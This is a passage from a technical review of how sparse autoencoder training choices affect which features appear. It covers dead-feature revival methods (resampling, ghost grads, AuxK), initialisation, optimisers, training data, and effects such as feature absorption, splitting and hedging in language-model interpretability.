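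TopK rules have no L1 penalty, but features can still die. A feature that never ranks among the top k gets no update from the reconstruction error, even if its score is positive. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) traces much of this to the way encoders calculate scores. The usual score is the product of the length of the feature's encoder weights, the length of the activation, and the cosine of the angle between them. A few features with long encoder weights can therefore rank in the top k on most inputs and leave the rest without updates. In a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the language model Qwen3-8B, 91.7% of the features were dead after 50 million tokens.

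Features can also die in large groups. Naihin and Stambler tried an encoder in which each feature learned how strongly to respond to the length of the activation. Features that happened to fire more often early on became more sensitive to length, which raised the cutoff the others had to pass. Around step 5,500, about 43,000 of the 65,536 features died within 500 steps. Training included an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, but 83% were still dead at the end.

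### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by replacing them at four points during training. The procedure was:

1. Find every feature that has not fired in the last 12,500 training steps.
2. Calculate the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. For each dead feature, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Set the feature's direction to that input, scaled to length 1.
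5. Point its encoder weights the same way, at one fifth of the average length for live features, and set its offset to zero.
6. Clear the optimiser's record of past updates for the weights that have changed.

Suppose there are only two inputs, with losses of 1 and 3. The squares are 1 and 9, so the draw picks the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. Without squaring, the probabilities would be 0.25 and 0.75. If two features are dead, there is an 81% chance that both start from the second input. They would then be identical and receive identical updates, so they would stay identical unless the code prevents repeated draws or adds noise.

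Squaring the loss also gives unusual inputs a lot of influence. If 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, that one input would supply about half of the new features. Activations with a large norm are also more likely to be selected. If the SAE reconstructs two activations equally well in proportion to their length, but one is twice as long, the longer one has four times the squared error and about sixteen times the chance of selection. Selection therefore depends partly on an activation's length, and a different scaling of the loss would give the new features to different inputs.

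In the small example from Tang and colleagues described earlier, one feature covers two concepts and the other is dead. The error is the same on both concepts, so resampling is equally likely to pick either. If it picks the first, the dead feature gets direction (1, 0) and an activation of about 0.28 on that concept. With a ReLU encoder, the error on the first concept immediately falls from 0.5 to about 0.3, and training can continue from there.

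Small starting weights suit an L1 SAE, but they can defeat the purpose of resampling in a TopK SAE. In Tang and colleagues' example, only the strongest feature can fire on each input. The old feature has an activation of 1 and the new one only 0.28, so the new one never fires and is effectively dead again.

### Ghost grads

In January 2024 Anthropic proposed replacing resampling with an extra loss term called ghost grads, which gives dead features (those that have not fired for 2 million tokens) a gradient during ordinary training. After its normal run, the SAE runs again with only the dead features. This second run uses an exponential function instead of ReLU, so every dead feature has a positive output and a nonzero gradient. The method scales the dead features' combined output to half the length of the residual from the normal run, then measures its distance from that residual. It rescales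 this error to match the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss.

Because the combined output is always shorter than the residual, training tends to increase the dead features' scores until some of them fire normally. It also turns their directions towards the residual. The final rescaling makes the extra term as large as the whole reconstruction loss, whether one feature is dead or ten thousand are.

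Anthropic reported that ghost grads left very few dead features, often none, and that the resulting SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation. But in very large SAEs, more than half of the features could be dead even with resampling, so training a smaller SAE with ghost grads often looked like a better use of the same computation.

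A month later Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every feature as dead for an initial stretch of training, so ghost grads had been acting on the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, even excluding the ghost term. The researchers said they did not understand well when or why the method helped. It had greatly improved one-layer models, but made little difference in early experiments on larger models. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to replicate the method in 2024, resampling did better.

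By March, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful improvements from several of its earlier changes, including ghost grads, which it had recommended about two months before. Other changes to training, including bug fixes, had made the earlier ones unnecessary.

Ghost grads may well have helped with the recipe Anthropic was using when it reported the January result, but the benefit depended on the rest of that recipe and on a bug. All of these comparisons also concern only losses and counts of live features. An SAE trained with the bug could have learned a noticeably different list of features from one trained without it, and the training loss would not show the difference.

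### AuxK and the pre-activation loss

The most widely used extra loss today is AuxK, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Like ghost grads, it asks dead features to predict the residual, but it uses only the dead features with the highest scores on each input. If D is that set, the total loss is

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\Big\|(x-\hat{x}) - \sum_{i\in D} z_i\,d_i\Big\|^2$$

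where z<sub>i</sub> is the activation that a dead feature would have if it did not have to compete with the live ones. This solves the problem that resampling had in the example, because a dead feature can now learn without first winning a place in the top k.

The loss has three constants. Naihin and Stambler set the weight α to 1/32 and the size of D to 2,048, and they count a feature as dead after 10 million silent tokens. Their activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the size of D is usually about half the number of dimensions. They also report that the loss made no difference in some runs of 5 million tokens. If the threshold in those runs was still 10 million, no feature could have counted as dead.

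The threshold matters most for rare concepts, because a method for reviving useless features can remove useful ones that seldom fire. Suppose a feature correctly represents something that occurs at random about once in 5 million tokens. It has about a 67% chance of staying silent for 2 million tokens, and about a 14% chance for 10 million. Under the threshold for ghost grads, this feature would be classed as dead most of the time, and training would keep pulling it towards whatever the SAE currently reconstructs badly. Resampling with a short threshold would overwrite it entirely.

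Training on the residual also gives a revived feature a different starting point than training on an input would. In Tang and colleagues' example, the residual is (½, −½) when the first concept is present and (−½, ½) when the second is. If the dead feature leans slightly towards the first concept, AuxK pulls its direction towards (½, −½), the difference between the concepts rather than either concept. If two features can be active at once, the SAE can then reach zero error without separating the concepts. One feature fires on both concepts with direction (0, 1), and the other adds (1, −1) whenever the first concept is present. A sparsity penalty would favor the clean solution, which needs only one active feature per input, but training would have to reach it from a different starting point.

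Implementations do not always follow this distinction. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of resampling that resets features to directions taken from the residual, whereas Bricken and colleagues used the input itself. Conversely, Tang and colleagues write the auxiliary loss with the whole activation as its target instead of the residual. That may be a slip, but implementing it as written would train dead features to relearn what the live ones already represent.

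The small penalty on silent features in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, called the pre-activation loss, works differently. It depends on how far each feature falls short of its threshold on an input:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_i - (w_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\,\|d_i\|$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the threshold and λ<sub>P</sub> is the penalty's weight. The formula does not include the residual. For a dead feature, each update raises the offset and adds a small multiple of the current input to the encoder weights. Over many inputs, these additions turn the encoder towards the average activation. The feature therefore tends to start firing again on inputs that resemble the average, and the reconstruction error begins to shape it only after that. Resampling starts a feature from one badly reconstructed input, AuxK starts it from a pattern in the residual, and the pre-activation loss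 starts it from what most inputs have in common. It is not known whether training erases these differences.

Naihin and Stambler write that all the major public recipes they know of include an auxiliary loss or an equivalent. However, Vafaii and colleagues note that the original Gemma Scope collection had no separate loss for dead features. Comparing that collection with SAEs trained with AuxK would mix the effect of this loss with the effects of all the other differences between them.

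### Do revived features find real directions?

We can interpret a successful revival in two ways. Training may have missed real features because of bad luck or a harsh penalty, and revival provides another chance to find them. Or the SAE may already have found what it could, and revival makes the dead latents represent whatever reduces the remaining error.

Tang and colleagues support the first reading, arguing that resampling helps training escape the sticking points described earlier, where one feature merges several concepts. To test this, they trained SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activations each. Resampling after step 5,000 led to a lower final loss. But this result fits both readings, since almost any additional live feature can reduce the error a little. They did not compare the features, so the experiment doesn't show that resampling separated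 the merged concepts.

Artificial data allows a more direct test. Vafaii and colleagues used a benchmark with 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with the same number of features. They compared original recipes with versions modified to keep features alive. The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka recipes used resampling, while the modified BatchTopK recipe used MinFire, which reserves a place in each batch for every feature's strongest positive activation. Each table cell gives the mean over three seeds for the original recipe, followed by the result of a single run of the modified one. The match is the average similarity to the true directions, and the last column is the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, for detecting the rarest quarter of the true features.

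| SAE | Dead features | Match with true directions | Detection of rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1,672 → 504 | 0.54 → 0.81 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 8,092 → 367 | 0.48 → 0.86 | 0.19 → 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 → 495 | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.41 → 0.85 |

These improvements are large, but besides changing how features are revived, the modified recipes also lowered the learning rate towards the end of training and used different sparsity targets. BatchTopK and Matryoshka had an auxiliary loss, AuxK, both before and after the modifications, so their results show the combined effect of adding MinFire or resampling to AuxK and making the other changes.

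A rough calculation helps separate the effect of having fewer dead features from that of having better live ones. Random directions at this size would match at about 0.15. If dead features match no better than that, the live features would have averaged about 0.81 in the original JumpReLU SAE and about 0.88 in the modified one. Most of the improvement would then come from having twice as many live features of similar quality, as one would expect if revival recovers real directions. For BatchTopK, the same calculation gives 0.58 before and 0.83 after, so only about a tenth of the improvement would come from having fewer dead features, and the rest from better live ones. MinFire, the learning rate or the new sparsity target could have improved the live features, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

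MinFire also affects rare features, which might explain why BatchTopK has the lowest score in the last column. With a batch of 1,024 inputs and a target of 45 active features per input, the reserved places can take up more than a third of the total. The rarest true features occur on one input in 2,000, so any given one is absent from about 60% of batches. In those batches, MinFire can make the matching feature fire on something else.

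Even so, the benchmark is a favorable setting for revival. Every feature in the dictionary, including a revived one, has a true direction to learn. Resampling is also unlikely to mistake the rarest concept's feature for a dead one. A feature had to be silent for at least about 100,000 inputs before it was resampled, and the rarest concept would occur around 50 times in that many inputs. Concepts in a language model can be far rarer.

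The same experiments show that a feature can be live without being accurate. An SAE with an L1 penalty had fewer than 1% dead features, but its match was only 0.65, well below that of the modified SAEs that had more dead features. Vafaii and colleagues also tested their own method, in which overlapping features normally suppress each other. When they allowed features only to excite each other, in a smaller test with 4,096 features, almost all of the features fired but the match was 0.28.

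### What happens without the auxiliary loss?

Naihin and Stambler compared the standard encoder with one whose scores depend mostly on the angle between the activation and the feature's encoder weights, and much less on their lengths. With AuxK on, both encoders kept at least 99% of their features alive on Qwen3-8B and reconstructed the activations equally well. Without AuxK, in smaller SAEs with 16,384 features and 50 million training tokens, the standard encoder had 61%, 83% and 78% of its features dead at layers 9, 18 and 27, while the new encoder had 41%, 72% and 28%. The gap was wider on Gemma 2 2B, with 54% to 69% dead for the standard encoder and almost none for the new one.

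So the auxiliary loss can hide a large difference between two recipes. A researcher who looked only at the finished SAEs would see two full dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, and would have no reason to suspect that one encoder needed the auxiliary loss much more than the other to fill its dictionary.

The two full dictionaries also contained different features. In the main experiment, with 65,536 features and AuxK on, only 8,661 features matched across the encoders in both direction and activations. Another 55,789 live features appeared only in the standard SAE, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norm. Naihin and Stambler then predicted labels, such as a text's language or topic, from the five most useful features. The standard SAE's average accuracy was 78.4% using only the matched features and 78.3% using the full dictionary, so its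 other live features did not improve accuracy. In the new SAE, the unmatched features raised accuracy from 81.1% to 88.9%.

Both SAEs used the same auxiliary loss, so whether features are useful for these tasks evidently depends on how the encoder selects them as well as on keeping them alive. Naihin and Stambler don't report which features had died and returned, so their results don't show that AuxK filled the standard SAE with features for long activations, even though squared error gives such activations more weight. Their explanation is that the standard score favors long activations with or without an auxiliary loss. Eight classification tasks also cover only a small part of what a language model represents, so features that add nothing to these tasks may still represent something else.

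Naihin and Stambler revived features without the auxiliary loss by fixing the length of the encoder weights in an SAE that keeps the k largest activations by absolute value. The share of dead features fell from 92.4% to zero, so the number of live features rose from about 5,000 to 65,536. Accuracy at predicting labels from the single best feature fell from 69.0% to 66.8%. This drop is too small to interpret, because the paper's tables give accuracies of 53.0%, 69.4% and 73.1% for what looks like the same standard BatchTopK set-up. Still, accuracy would probably have risen if the 60,000 additional features had represented many of the tested concepts.

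The readability of the live features doesn't settle the matter either. A language model judged 82% of live features interpretable in the standard SAE trained without the auxiliary loss, and 20% in the main experiment, which used the loss. Meaningless revived features could explain the drop, but the main experiment also used a stricter test, a dictionary four times as wide and five times as much training data. The paper also gives different counts of live features, 64,450 for the standard SAE in one place and between 17,300 and 18,700 for each SAE in another, presumably because a smaller sample of text gives rare features less chance to fire.

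Revival also changes how often features fire. If an SAE must use 80 features per token and only 5,440 are alive, as in the TopK example above, the average live feature fires on about 1.5% of tokens. If all 65,536 were alive, the average would be 0.12%. A researcher would then report that the average live feature fires about one-twelfth as often, even though the network's activations were the same.

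Both readings may be correct, but for different dictionaries. If a dictionary has no more features than the network has concepts, as in Vafaii and colleagues' benchmark, reviving dead features can recover real directions that training missed. If it has more, the extra features must be copies, mixtures or fragments, like the near-copies that Song and colleagues found in their oversized dictionaries. For a language model, nobody knows which case applies at a given dictionary width.

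None of the studies described here trained the same SAE with and without revival and then matched the two feature lists. That comparison would show whether revival only adds features or also changes the ones that would have survived anyway. It likely changes them too, because all the features share the same reconstruction error. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would then help to show whether the revived features are filler. They would be hard to dismiss as filler if they returned about as often as features that never died, but if they returned much less often, some of the findings in a study that counts them would probably be products of its training settings.

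## Do warmup schedules, initialisation, optimisers and training data change which features appear?

In April 2024 Anthropic described a training recipe that, without resampling or ghost grads, left less than 1% of features dead at the end of training. Ordinary settings, such as the loss, the starting weights and the schedule, were therefore enough to keep almost all the features active. These settings could also affect what the features represent, but most tests of them measure only the loss or the number of dead features.

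### Sparsity warmup

Sparsity warmup starts the penalty weight λ at zero and raises it gradually. Features therefore form while the penalty is weak, when the SAE can use many of them to reconstruct one input. As λ rises, training pushes the SAE to use fewer features per input.

In the April 2024 recipe, λ reaches its final value after the first 5% of training (10,000 of the default 200,000 steps). In Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, it reaches its final value only at the last step. Both recipes also lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to zero over the last 20% of the run, so in the January recipe the weights have stopped changing by the time the penalty reaches full strength. Weighted by the learning rate, the average penalty is about 97% of its final value in the April recipe and about 45% in the January one. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse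 Autoencoders* (2025) also uses a warmup that lasts the whole run.

It is unclear how much the length of the warmup matters. The April researchers say they "haven't ablated every decision". They looked for changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the recipe at roughly the same loss, though they say the loss is not what they ultimately care about. The January recipe also has a different sparsity rule, batch size and initialisation, so comparing the two recipes would not isolate the effect of the warmup.

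The April researchers also found that, in some cases, training for twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. If total activation stayed the same while 30% fewer features were active, each active feature was about 40% stronger on average. Because the dictionary was half as wide, the average feature fired on about 40% more inputs. Someone describing the features of these two SAEs would report quite different firing rates, even though their losses were nearly the same. The comparison changed two settings at once, so it does not show the effect of training length alone.

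### Lowering k during training

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to warm up, but researchers can start with a large k and lower it. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) describes an SAE for image embeddings in which k falls from 128 to 16 over the first 10,000 steps, so eight times as many features can be trained on each input at the start as at the end. The EleutherAI library *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* offers a linear schedule for lowering k as an experimental option, and developers have reported informally that it reduces dead features. *SoftSAE* (2026) lowers both k and the softness of the rule that selects features, and removing these schedules made reconstruction slightly worse.

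*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives better evidence on the features themselves. They built artificial activations from 50 known directions, with 11 active on an average input, and trained BatchTopK SAEs for 30,000 steps. L0 moved steadily from its starting value to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then stayed there. An SAE that started with L0 at 20 learned the correct directions, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong directions at the end, even though both finished with the same L0.

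An SAE with too few active features can reduce its error by mixing directions that tend to occur together. With L0 fixed at 5, the SAE's learned mixtures had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions. Training therefore favors the mixtures while L0 is too low, and the SAE can remain stuck near them after L0 rises. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that starting with L0 too high is safer because the SAE has no similar incentive to stay at its early solution.

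Sparsity warmup also approaches the final L0 from above, which this result suggests is safer than approaching it from below. However, an SAE trained with L0 fixed at 11 also learned the correct directions. The experiment shows that starting too sparse can do lasting damage, but not that starting dense is better than keeping L0 constant. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, and a schedule that ends too low would still favor mixtures.

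### Starting weights

Many recipes begin with the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder directions, so that each feature initially responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. If these directions are random with length r, and the offsets are zero, the average initial reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m r^2}{2n}\,x$$

because about half of the m features fire on any input. Anthropic's April recipe suggests r = 0.1 in most cases. With 512-dimensional activations, 131,072 features would start with a reconstruction about 1.3 times as large as the input, and a million features would start with one about ten times too large. This fits the researchers' observation that the initial error grew with width, which they expected to cause problems in very wide SAEs. The January recipe multiplies the starting encoder weights by n/m, which cancels this growth.

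Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show why it can help to set the starting offsets from data, as the January recipe does. Activations often have a large average μ, and a feature's score on an input splits into two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, the feature never fires, whatever the value of the second part. Simon and colleagues measure this problem with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each activation. For a random direction, γ is roughly the typical size of the fixed part relative to the variation between inputs. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that TopK left dead at the start. With identical SAE settings, almost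 no features were dead on GPT-2, but over 70% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

Setting the offsets from data should remove this bias at the start, because they compensate for the fixed part of each score. Without such offsets, features that initially point toward the average activation are more likely to survive. That could affect which concepts the SAE learns, but the evidence covers only which features die.

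Delisle and Tan (2026) test this more directly in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied a middle layer of GPT-2 in which 97% of the activation variance lies along a single direction. A TopK SAE can represent that direction with one feature, or with several partly aligned features whose components in other directions cancel, and different seeds produce different sets of features. They ranked features by how much deleting each one harmed GPT-2's predictions. Only 5.5% of the top 50 had a match with similarity above 0.7 in another run.

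They then started one of the SAE's 3,072 features along the dominant direction and let it move during training. The share of top-50 features with a partner rose to 68%, and the median number of partly aligned features fell from 65 to one. Changing a single starting direction therefore changed most of the features that a researcher would have examined first. It also made reconstruction worse outside the dominant direction, where the unexplained share of the variance rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. A researcher who chose the initialisation with the lower loss would have rejected the more reproducible one.

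Starting every run from the same initialisation can also make a method look more stable than it is. Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of cluster centers in the activations, and reported that repeated runs gave similar dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the runs all started from the same centers, so their dictionaries were identical before training. They compared pairs of runs with and without this shared start. The distances below are one minus the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, so lower values mean closer agreement.

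| SAE | Image model (DINOv2) | Language model (Pythia-160M) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary SAEs with the shared start agreed more closely than archetypal ones. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, archetypal SAEs with different random starts were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, measured by nearest neighbors, while ordinary SAEs were about 0.17 apart. So the archetypal constraint does not explain the agreement, at least at the settings tested. But sharing a start may not be the only reason for the low distances in the last row. Cluster centers lie near common activations, so features that start there may have less far to move. Two runs with the same random start would separate these explanations, but the comparison did not include such a pair.

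The match between encoder and decoder can also disappear during training. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measured the product w<sub>i</sub>·d<sub>i</sub> for each feature and found one group near 1 and another near 0. A feature can reproduce an input of a times d<sub>i</sub> by itself only if the product is 1, because the encoder must return the activation a. Forcing the product to stay at 1 reduced dead features from about 20% to almost none in SAEs with 4,096 features. It also made dictionaries from different seeds more similar on Gemma 2 2B. This is some evidence that the constraint changes the features as well as keeping them alive. But the constraint acts throughout training, so the result doesn't show the effect of matching the encoder and decoder only at initialisation.

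### The Gemma Scope seed

A shared seed also matters when comparing layers. Balagansky and colleagues used Hungarian matching to align the features of SAEs on adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and reported positive results. Their SAEs came from the original Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the results probably depend on its shared seed.

If two SAEs trained on adjacent layers have the same shape and seed, feature 5 can start with the same weights in both. Adjacent layers have similar activations, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Feature 5 in one SAE might therefore end up close to feature 5 in the other partly because neither moved far from their common start. One could check this without retraining by counting how often matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. With unrelated seeds and dictionaries of 16,384 features, this would happen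 in about one in 16,384 matches.

Some matches between layers probably reflect features that persist from one layer to the next, rather than artefacts of the shared seed. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features with a match in the next layer were mostly ones that also reappeared across seeds. The Gemma Scope comparison cannot show how many features persist without SAEs from different seeds.

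### Adam, Muon and Signum

Most SAE recipes use Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Signum uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, so every weight moves by the same amount. Muon adjusts each weight matrix's update to have similar strength in all directions. Developers report informally that Muon and Signum leave fewer dead features than Adam and cut training time by about half.

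The choice of optimiser may also affect which features appear. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares Muon with gradient descent in ordinary networks. In a simplified linear model, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, while a simplified Muon learns all the patterns in the same time. In an image task that a network could solve using either a digit or a stray pixel, the pixel had more influence on the network trained with Muon, although the training data were the same. An SAE trained with Muon might likewise learn weak directions earlier, before stronger features have absorbed them, but this experiment did not involve SAEs.

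An optimiser that reaches a lower loss does not necessarily learn better features. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent over 24 runs. At the highest learning rate, Adam reached a loss nearly 50% lower, but the features were of similar quality. These SAEs have no decoder and use a different loss, so the result may not apply to standard SAEs. A direct test would train standard SAEs with Adam and Muon from the same starting weights and match their features, but none of this work does so.

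### Training length and training text

The earlier comparisons showed that longer training makes different seeds agree more, but it also changes which features a single recipe produces. In informal experiments on GPT-2, SAEs trained on 100 million and 400 million tokens shared only about 70% of their features, although the loss had barely changed. The characteristics that distinguish stable features also change with training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, a classifier fitted after 50 million tokens of training was tested on features after 1 billion tokens. It picked the stable feature from a pair about 70% of the time, compared with about 87% for a classifier fitted at 1 billion tokens.

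The choice of training text may affect which features an SAE learns more than the seed does. Kissane and colleagues argued in 2024 that SAEs depend heavily on their training data, and the informal GPT-2 experiments also suggest this. Two SAEs with 12,288 features shared about 55% of them when trained on the same text with different seeds. When the seed was the same but the texts differed, they shared 29% for two broad collections, the Pile and RedPajama, and 6% for RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. SAEs trained on one text still achieved reasonably good reconstruction on another, so a good reconstruction score on new text does not show that an SAE would have learned the same features from it.

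Not all of this difference is an artefact. An SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a feature for programming errors, even if the network represents them. Its feature list describes the network's activations on that kind of text, and is misleading only if someone treats it as a list of everything the network represents.

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs become unreliable when they train on text unlike what the network has learned to handle. They therefore had each network generate its own training text, starting from only the marker that begins a document. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each text and counted one-to-one matches above 0.7.

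For Pythia-2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on text the network had generated, 23% when trained on text from the smaller Pythia-1.4B, and 13% to 22% when trained on three collections of instructions and answers. Training on the network's own text gave almost no advantage for Pythia-1.4B, where the SAEs shared 71% of their features on that text and on two of the instruction collections, and 61% on the third. With only two seeds per setting, small differences like these could be chance.

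In four of the five networks compared, SAEs trained on text generated by the network itself shared fewer features across seeds than those trained on either the Pile or FineWeb, another web collection. For Llama 3.2 3B, the shared fraction was 18% with generated text and 22% with each web collection. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text was not varied enough. The first tokens of its documents covered only a small part of the vocabulary, from 0.4% for Gemma 2B to 21% for GPT-2.

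They also counted "fake features", defined as features that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. SAEs trained on generated text had a smaller share of these in five of seven networks, all except the Pythia models. This shows that the training text affects how features respond to random tokens, but it doesn't show that the features are fake. A network still produces activations when it reads random tokens, and a feature that fires on them may describe something the network does represent, such as a token's position or the absence of any recognizable word.

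## How do the sparsity rule and the dictionary size decide which features appear?

Random seeds, starting weights and training schedules mainly affect which of several solutions training reaches. The sparsity rule and the dictionary size also change which solution has the lowest loss, so better training would not remove their effects. In simple cases, one can calculate that a dictionary misdescribing the network has a lower loss than an accurate one.

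### A parent concept and a child concept

Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular directions a and d, each of length 1, and "dog" is present only when "animal" is. The activation for a cat is then a, and the activation for a dog is a + d. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both inputs perfectly:

| | {animal, dog} | {animal, animal-plus-dog} |
|---|---|---|
| Active features on a cat | 1 | 1 |
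| L1 cost on a cat | 1 | 1 |
| Active features on a dog | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost on a dog | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |

The dictionaries have the same L1 penalty on cats, but the second has a lower penalty on dogs, so the sparsity term favors it. No dictionary could lower the penalty further, because the L1 penalty for a perfect reconstruction is never less than the length of the activation, which is √2 for a dog.

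With the second dictionary, the "animal" feature must not activate on dogs, since "animal-plus-dog" already contains its direction. An ordinary encoder can do this with the weights a − d for "animal", which give an activation of 1 on a cat and 0 on a dog. The feature's direction is exactly right, but a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it might conclude that the network does not treat dogs as animals.

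TopK has no L1 penalty but can lead to the same result. If k is 1, the first dictionary has to leave out either "animal" or "dog" on every dog input. This gives it a squared error of 1, while the second dictionary has no error.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this pattern feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first produced it with artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions, one for each concept. When the concepts occurred independently, an L1 SAE recovered all four. Then they made one concept (the child), present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another (the parent), present on 25%. The parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's feature took on both directions. The other two features were unaffected.

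The researchers looked for absorption in a real network using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. One Gemma Scope SAE, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 59, has a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but does not fire on "short". A different feature fires on variants of "short", and its direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction, which the researchers found separately using a classifier trained on labelled words. This component is about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

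Deleting the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than deleting any other feature did. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before deleting it. So the network was using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the feature that seemed to represent this information did not activate.

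They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the main features don't fire at all and a single other feature takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed direction.

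### Do wider dictionaries contain the same features?

Widening a dictionary can also replace a general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Splitting is not necessarily an error. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate features for words starting with "L" and "l", which a network may well distinguish. But a researcher counting the network's concepts for that letter will get one or two depending on the SAE.

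A wide dictionary can also combine unrelated concepts into a single feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could represent them with six features and use two for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine could have one feature for each combination and use only one for the blue square. If the color and shape directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty again falls from 2 to 1.41, even though color and shape are independent and the nine features contain no new information.

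Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. Their method, SAE stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Adding "novel" features, those with no cosine similarity above 0.7 to any feature in the smaller SAE, tended to lower the error. Adding features that did have a close match tended to raise it, because the combined SAE then represented the same thing twice. Using these features to replace their matches in the smaller SAE, instead of adding them, lowered the error on average.

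Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE have a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs that activate this feature, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the larger SAE. The smaller SAE therefore seems to lack something that the larger one represents. However, SAEs of the same width trained with different seeds also have many unmatched features, so width may not account for all 657. The count also depends on the similarity threshold for a match, which Leask and colleagues chose by judgement, using 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2.

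Researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of a wide SAE, instead of on the network's activations, to find out whether the wide SAE's features are combinations of simpler ones. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features to describe 49,152 directions, and used about four for each. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the parts also resembled features in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

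This is good evidence that many features in wide SAEs can be divided further, but weaker evidence that the parts are the network's own units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it has its own width and sparsity rule, so different settings could have produced a different breakdown. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features. They are unsure whether such a list exists, and suggest choosing a width to suit the task.

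### What happens when the dictionary is too narrow?

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for absorption but can make one feature mix two concepts. Suppose 30% of inputs contain "animal" alone, 10% contain "animal" and "dog", and the SAE has only one feature, which uses the same direction of length 1 for its encoder and decoder. If the feature represents "animal" correctly, it misses the "dog" part of every dog input, and the average squared error is 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the feature points along a + 0.3d, where a and d are the directions for "animal" and "dog". The feature then adds some "dog" to inputs that contain only "animal", but this adds less error than the feature removes from the dog inputs.

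Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. For the frequencies in this example, they found that the best direction was a mixture whether or not they used an L1 penalty. A penalty cannot prevent the mixing because the feature already fires on every dog, so including some of "dog" does not make it fire more often. Hedging also occurred without one concept implying the other: when two concepts tended not to appear together, the feature for one took on a negative component of the other.

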